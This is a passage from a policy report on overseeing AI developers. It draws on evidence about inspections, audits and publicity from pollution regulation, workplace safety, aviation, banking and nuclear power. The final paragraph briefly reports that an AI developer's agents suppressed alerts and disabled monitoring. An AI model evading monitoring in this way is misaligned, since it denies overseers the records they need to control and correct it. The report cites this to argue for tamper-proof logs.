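The estimate of 210 inspections is still weak evidence that publicity could replace inspections, because each release reported violations that an inspector had found and the penalty that followed. California has nothing comparable to announce under SB 53, because it has not publicly found that any developer broke the act. Its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack named a company, but the court has not yet ruled.

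### Public and private complaints about polluters in China

The most direct test of whether a complaint is more effective when it is public comes from China. The government requires 24,620 industrial plants to run automatic monitors that record their emissions every hour. These plants produce more than three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Since 2013, local authorities have had to publish the readings online next to each plant's legal limit. Anyone can see a violation as it happens, yet more than a third of the plants broke a limit in 2019.

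Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, assigned the plants at random to three groups and ran the experiment from May to December 2020. Graduate students checked each day's apparent violations without knowing which group a plant was in. What happened next depended on the group:

- **No appeal.** The researchers did nothing about violations by about a seventh of the plants.
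- **Private appeal.** For about five-sevenths, a volunteer complained in a way the public couldn't see. Most of these complaints went to the local environmental agency through its website, its hotline or a direct message, and some went to the plant by phone.
- **Public appeal.** For the remaining seventh, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the agency.

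The public and private appeals had almost the same wording. Plants in the group without appeals broke a limit on 0.94% of days. Private appeals cut that rate by about 24%, and public appeals cut it by about 62%. Public appeals also reduced the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2%, while the effect of private appeals was too small to distinguish from chance.

A second random assignment helps explain the difference. The researchers paid a company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to half of the public posts, which otherwise got fewer than one on average. Agencies were about 40% more likely to reply to the posts with added likes and shares, and over 60% more likely to provide proof of an inspection or audit. Officials had told the researchers that they tried to settle complaints before these grew into unrest, over which several local directors had lost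 their jobs. In the published version, Buntaine and colleagues (2024) conclude that public appeals shifted regulators' attention away from economic growth and toward preventing unrest.

Buntaine and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Privately telling both the agency and the plant was little better than telling only one. In data from outside the experiment, several private complaints about one violation did no more than a single complaint. Threatening to go to a higher level of government also made no clear difference.

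The agencies might also have dealt with these complaints by neglecting other polluters. To test this, the researchers assigned 95% of plants to the appeal groups in some cities and 70% in others. The air in the 95% cities contained about 3.5% less sulphur dioxide than the air in the 70% cities, which suggests that officials did more than shift their attention from one plant to another, though the estimate is imprecise.

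The private appeals don't fit the pattern well. Most met all four conditions, since they were short, named a plant, relied on an automatic reading, and reached officials with the power to fine it, but they achieved less than half as much as public appeals. Someone with the power to act also needs a reason to act, and in this experiment the reason seems to have been that other people were watching.

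It is unclear how far this applies elsewhere. A Chinese official worried about unrest and a Californian attorney general who has to win elections face different pressures, and either might respond more strongly to publicity. Compliance was also unusually easy for these plants. On a handful of visits with inspectors, the researchers saw that almost all the large polluters already had the equipment they needed and sometimes switched it off to save money. An AI developer can switch a monitor back on just as easily, but it may need months to build a safeguard that doesn't exist yet.

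The Chinese experiment casts some doubt on confidential complaints about AI. Judging by its results, a member of the public who reports an incident to California under SB 53 would probably do better to tell the public at the same time. Going public is harder for an employee who wants to stay anonymous or whose evidence would help an attacker. The state could help by publishing how many complaints it receives and how it responds, without revealing their details.

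### An industry's promise without sanctions

Chemical companies made a joint promise and for years faced little publicity about whether they kept it. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, created Responsible Care in 1989. Every member had to adopt the programme, which covered more than 100 management practices.

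The programme had several features familiar from AI. Its codes required companies to work on reducing pollution, but each company set its own targets. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association. Nobody outside the company had to verify them. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

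King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. American factories must by law report their emissions of listed chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, and King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

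Companies that were dirtier than others in their part of the industry were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox used a method that removes fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that method relies mostly on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is fairly good evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' progress, and much weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

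Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data don't capture. King and Lenox accept, for example, that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The industry also cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. The programme might have helped by drawing attention to companies that stayed out, a benefit that comparing members with non-members would miss.

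King and Lenox suggest that the programme worked partly as a "smoke screen", because outsiders found it harder to tell which companies were making an effort once every member could point to the same code. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself, so each firm is tempted to leave the effort to others. An AI company that signs a joint accord could face the same temptation, because an accident at one developer may bring stricter rules for all of them.

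A comparison of Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's own programme supports the same conclusion. King and Lenox cite research that credits the nuclear programme with reducing the risk of accidents, partly because a government regulator backed it. They propose that "informed outsiders" should administer sanctions, and suggest government bodies, independent certifiers, the press and campaign groups. The chemical industry later moved somewhat in that direction. By 2002 it had introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the same article, Lenox said the industry had been getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

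King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because a law made every large factory report the same kinds of emissions in the same format, whether or not it had joined the program. AI has no such record, so a researcher would have no common measure of safety for testing whether the companies that signed the September 2026 accord became safer than those that didn't.

### How a system card compares

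| | Hygiene grade | OSHA press release | Public appeal in China | Responsible Care | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the message | One letter | A press release | A social media post | A yearly self-assessment of over 100 practices | Up to hundreds of pages |
| Does it name a firm? | Yes | Yes | Yes | The public knew who belonged, but not how well each did | Yes |
| Who made the finding? | A county inspector | A federal inspector | An automatic monitor | The company | The company, with some outside tests |
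| Who can act on it? | Diners | Workers and their unions | An agency that can issue fines | A trade association that had never expelled anyone for falling short | Customers, staff and, where a law applies, officials |

A system card's biggest weakness is its length. Evidence on readership suggests that few people finish very long documents, and a summary at the front only partly solves this because the company chooses what goes in it. A restaurant's hygiene grade is short because an inspector has already judged the restaurant. Most of a system card's length comes from evidence that specialists need, so adding a separate one-page verdict from an outsider would be better than shortening the card.

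System cards name the firm, but readers learn less from this than in the other cases because they can seldom use the cards to compare firms. With restaurant grades, they can see that a restaurant with a C is worse than its neighbour with an A.

Two AI cases complicate the pattern about who made the finding. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was short, named OpenAI and reached the attorney general, but it relied on a disputed reading of OpenAI's framework, and no public action followed. The protest about hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 succeeded within about a day, although the evidence came from Anthropic's own card, which the company could hardly deny. Who wrote the finding may therefore matter less than whether the company can plausibly dispute it. An inspector's report and a company's own admission are both hard to dispute, while a campaigner's interpretation usually isn't.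 But companies choose which admissions to make, so outsiders are still needed to find whatever they leave out.

The last condition is difficult for a system card to meet because the people who can act on the card often have no particular reason to. OSHA's press releases helped workers who wanted safer jobs, but customers who avoid a dangerous model do little to protect themselves. An attorney general can sue, but a weak test result on page 200 of a system card creates no public pressure to do so.

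An official notice about an AI developer's broken promise could meet all four conditions. It might state in two sentences that a named company released a named model without running a test it had promised. Officials could write such a notice today about a missing document or a late report. They would find it much harder to write one about whether a biology test was good enough, and a simple grade based on a poor test could reassure people about a dangerous model.

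## Experiments and failures of inspection in other industries

Hygiene grades and OSHA's press releases both relied on earlier inspections, so it matters whether inspections themselves do any good. Researchers have studied this in American workplaces and Indian factories, and official inquiries have examined two cases in which government oversight failed badly.

### Random inspections of dangerous workplaces

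Inspectors often visit a workplace because of an accident or a complaint, which makes it hard to measure how their visits affect injuries. The workplaces they visit have more injuries than others, but the visits didn't cause those injuries. Injury rates also tend to fall after a sudden rise, whether or not an inspector comes.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some of the firms it inspected in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the chosen firms with 409 that inspectors had not visited. Each comparison firm was in the same industry and region as the firm it was matched with and, if several qualified, was the closest in number of employees.

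Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18% for injuries and from 8% to 51% for costs.

The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using employers' own injury logs. Inspectors often make an employer keep fuller logs, so a successful inspection can appear to cause more injuries. A study of AI inspection would have the same problem, because a developer under inspection would probably record more incidents.

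The researchers also looked for harm to the businesses. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had closed, a difference that could easily be chance. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) gave ranges for the effects on growth. The range for employment was from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The range for sales was from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the study was too small to rule out serious harm.

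Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but a review by the Department of Labor rated its evidence as only moderate. The researchers didn't have the list Cal/OSHA drew names from, so they built their own comparison group. Injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections, which makes the result more believable.

A later study used a proper lottery, in which federal OSHA had randomly chosen which of 13,251 especially dangerous workplaces to inspect. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, being chosen reduced a workplace's serious injuries by 3% over about four years, just short of statistical significance, again with no sign of harm to business. But inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and later visited about a quarter of the others, which would make the measured effect smaller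 than the effect of an inspection itself.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an actual inspection in the same programme reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries, over five years. This estimate is probably higher because it covers a longer period and adjusts for the later visits. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per serious injury avoided.

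The effect of an inspection also depends on what inspectors look at. ISHN's *What's so scary about I2P2* describes a RAND study of California's rule that employers must have a programme for preventing injuries. The rule had a small effect, and the lead researcher, John Mendeloff, thought the main reason was that inspectors often read only the employer's written programme. Where inspectors looked further and found that employers had failed to train workers, fix hazards or investigate injuries, injury rates fell by more than 20% in two years, though some of these businesses may have been recovering from an unusually bad year. Only about 5% of inspections led to such findings. An official enforcing SB 53 could make the same mistake by confirming that a safety framework covers all ten subjects without checking whether the developer follows it.

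### Auditors whom the factory chooses and pays

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private auditor, who is supposed to measure its pollution on three visits and report to the regulator. An audit firm can't work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its licence for an inaccurate report.

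Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, high enough to cover the work.
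- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the engineers' readings.

The engineers also checked a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles (such as soot) in their boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had reported that 73% were just below the limit, but the engineers found that only 19% were. Many auditors probably hadn't taken all the measurements, since factories paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000.

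Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at factories under the new system, mostly because the dirtiest ones put less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This pattern probably arose because the regulator rarely threatened or imposed harsh penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases when a factory was over a limit by less than half, compared with more than 70% when pollution was over ten times the limit. An honest report was therefore much riskier for the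 worst polluters than for the rest. The estimated reduction also depends heavily on a few very dirty factories, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

Because the researchers made most of the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. The experiment was also too short to show whether auditors and the engineers checking them would eventually start to collude.

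The six companies in the September accord have to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026, and each can choose its own. These auditors may well behave better than Gujarat's, because there will be few of them and a scandal would be very public. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but note that in the United States that incentive hasn't reliably kept standards high without a regulator. AI auditors would also have only six possible clients under the accord, so an auditor that offended one could lose a sixth of the market.

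Under a Gujarat-style system for AI, developers would pay into a common fund, and a government body would assign each of them an auditor. The assignment might have to last several years, since an auditor needs time to learn how a company works. A second team would then repeat a random fifth of the auditor's tests. Suppose an auditor could gain $100,000 by overlooking a bad result, and a repeat test would always expose this. By Becker's formula, the auditor would have to lose at least $500,000 ($100,000 ÷ 0.2) in fines or future work if caught to remove the financial incentive to cheat.

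Repeating an auditor's work would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where two engineers at the same chimney should get similar readings. Two experts could honestly disagree about whether a company has followed its framework. But if the developer had to keep its records and a copy of the model, a second team could rerun a test or recount the security alerts the company's staff had reviewed. The results would also need consequences. Gujarat's worst polluters had reason to fear an honest report, while the accord sets no penalty for a bad audit.

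### More inspections and better targets

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also tested whether Gujarat's regulator should inspect factories more often. They doubled the rate of inspections at some factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves. When officials chose, they inspected half the factories less than once a year but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers used the experiment to model these choices, and estimated that an inspection officials had chosen reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental result. The random visits may also have been less useful because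 the regulator treated moderate violations mildly.

Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most.

OSHA had years of injury records and Gujarat's officials knew their factories, but AI inspectors would start without a comparable record of how developers run their tests. Random checks would help to build one, and they would make it harder for officials to spare a company they liked. An agency with 500 working days a year and 40 major releases to cover might spend five days on each release and keep the other 300 days for whatever looked most worrying.

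### Boeing and the officials who relied on it

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that a Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after take-off in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

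The FAA had delegated much of the checking of the 737 Max to Boeing's own employees. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that a congressional inquiry found that Boeing had withheld crucial safety information and that the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the inquiry's finding of "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the inquiry's report, so it isn't a neutral source.

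The FAA's oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX failed first at gathering information, because the agency depended on Boeing employees to tell it what it needed to know. It also failed at judging risks, because managers sometimes rejected concerns raised by the agency's own experts. The FAA then failed to act in time, letting the aircraft keep carrying passengers after the first crash until there was a second.

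The FAA had good reason to delegate. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than any official did, and the agency would have needed a much larger staff to do all the work itself. AI developers likewise know their models far better than any official does. But an agency that delegates nearly all the testing can no longer find out whether the company is doing it well. Officials who approve a model based on the developer's tests should therefore rerun some of them.

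The way Boeing presented the aircraft is a closer parallel with AI. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the FAA approved it by amending an existing certificate, as the 12th model derived from the original 737. This kind of approval focuses on what has changed. Google used similar reasoning when it relied on earlier evaluations for its Deep Think update. Reusing earlier work saves time, but someone other than the company should check that the new product is only a small change.

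### Silicon Valley Bank and the unfinished repairs

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did better at spotting problems. The bank collapsed in March 2023, and three days later Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, requested a review. In April, the Federal Reserve (2023) announced the review's findings that the bank's managers and board had failed to control its risks, and that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable it was becoming as it grew. When supervisors did find weaknesses, they had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

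American Banker's *Fed's Barr* reports that supervisors had noted clear mismanagement months before the collapse but had not realised how critical the risks were. Supervisors therefore failed partly in judging the risks and more seriously in acting on them. The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own work and may have been too lenient, but it had little reason to invent these failings. Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023) reports that both regulators promised stricter supervision afterwards.

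American bank supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, so depositors and investors can't press a bank to fix the problems supervisors find. Supervisors have good reason to do this, because if a regulator announced that a bank was weak, customers might rush to withdraw their money and destroy a bank that could have recovered.

That reason for secrecy hardly applies to AI developers, whose customers can't cause a bank run. Developers do need secrecy about flaws they haven't fixed, but an AI regulator could give a company a confidential finding with a deadline and, if the company missed it, announce that fact without describing the flaw. The announcement would also put pressure on the regulator. This matters because Chinese officials in Buntaine and colleagues' experiment responded much better to public complaints than to private ones.

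The two inquiries can't show how often oversight fails, because nobody holds an inquiry into a crash that an inspector prevented.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. It began placing them there in the late 1970s, and by 2022 it had about 150, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. According to the NRC, they visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. They sometimes come at night or on weekends. IPM Newsroom's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission resident inspectors keep an eye on Clinton plant* reports that the inspectors' office at the Clinton plant in Illinois is officially a small patch of federal land, and that they can go anywhere in the plant at any time.

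A nuclear plant might report that a pump passed its test. A resident inspector can see whether the staff followed the procedure, how many attempts they needed, and whether they ignored a warning light because it comes on every week. Workers can also bring concerns to the inspectors directly or anonymously (NRC, 2013). After OpenAI's dismissals, some staff at AI companies are probably unsure what they can tell an outside evaluator. A resident inspector could hear from them, but the law would have to protect those conversations.

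Inspectors who spend years at one nuclear plant are vulnerable to regulatory capture, and some used to work in the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore limits them to seven years at any plant, discourages them from socializing with plant employees, and requires them to disclose earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors. They also inspect other sites to stay objective, and specialists from regional offices visit to examine subjects such as fire protection and security. It is hard to tell how well resident inspection works, because there are no plants without resident inspectors for comparison.

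The NRC has generally published its inspection reports, with a rating of how much each finding matters for safety, so the public learns much more about a reactor's faults than about a bank's. The NRC does withhold the details of security weaknesses, and AI inspectors would probably have to withhold more, because a larger share of their findings would help an attacker.

The NRC has now "rebaselined" its oversight of reactors as part of a much wider revision of its rules, according to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September. The letter questions whether the agency has properly evaluated the combined effect of these changes on safety and independent oversight.

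### What AI inspectors would need

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors acted too late even though they had rules to apply, trained staff and legal access. AI inspectors have far fewer rules and trained staff, and much less legal access.

**Measurable standards.** An inspector in Gujarat can check a factory's smoke against a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, but no similar number defines when a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a biological weapon. Officials could already check some of developers' promises, such as whether the company ran every test in its framework on the final version of the model, how many people can copy the weights, and how quickly staff respond when a monitor raises an alert. They would have to watch for companies that do well on these measures and neglect what isn't measured.

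**Trained staff.** To qualify, NRC inspectors must pass an examination by a board of at least three people, and they take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years. AI inspectors would need refreshers much more often. Resident inspectors might not cost much. If each cost $400,000 a year, placing two at each of five developers would cost $4 million a year, a little over a quarter of CAISI's budget. It would be harder to hire the scarce specialists they would call on.

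The NRC's authority to inspect comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, so a plant's owner can't withdraw it after an embarrassing finding. CAISI and AISI test models by agreement with developers, though the SAFE AI bill would put government evaluators inside the companies. Walking around an office reveals little about a model, so an AI inspector would also need to read records of training, testing and internal use that neither the company's staff nor its models can alter. OpenAI has admitted that its agents were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which suggests that ordinary company logs may not be good enough.
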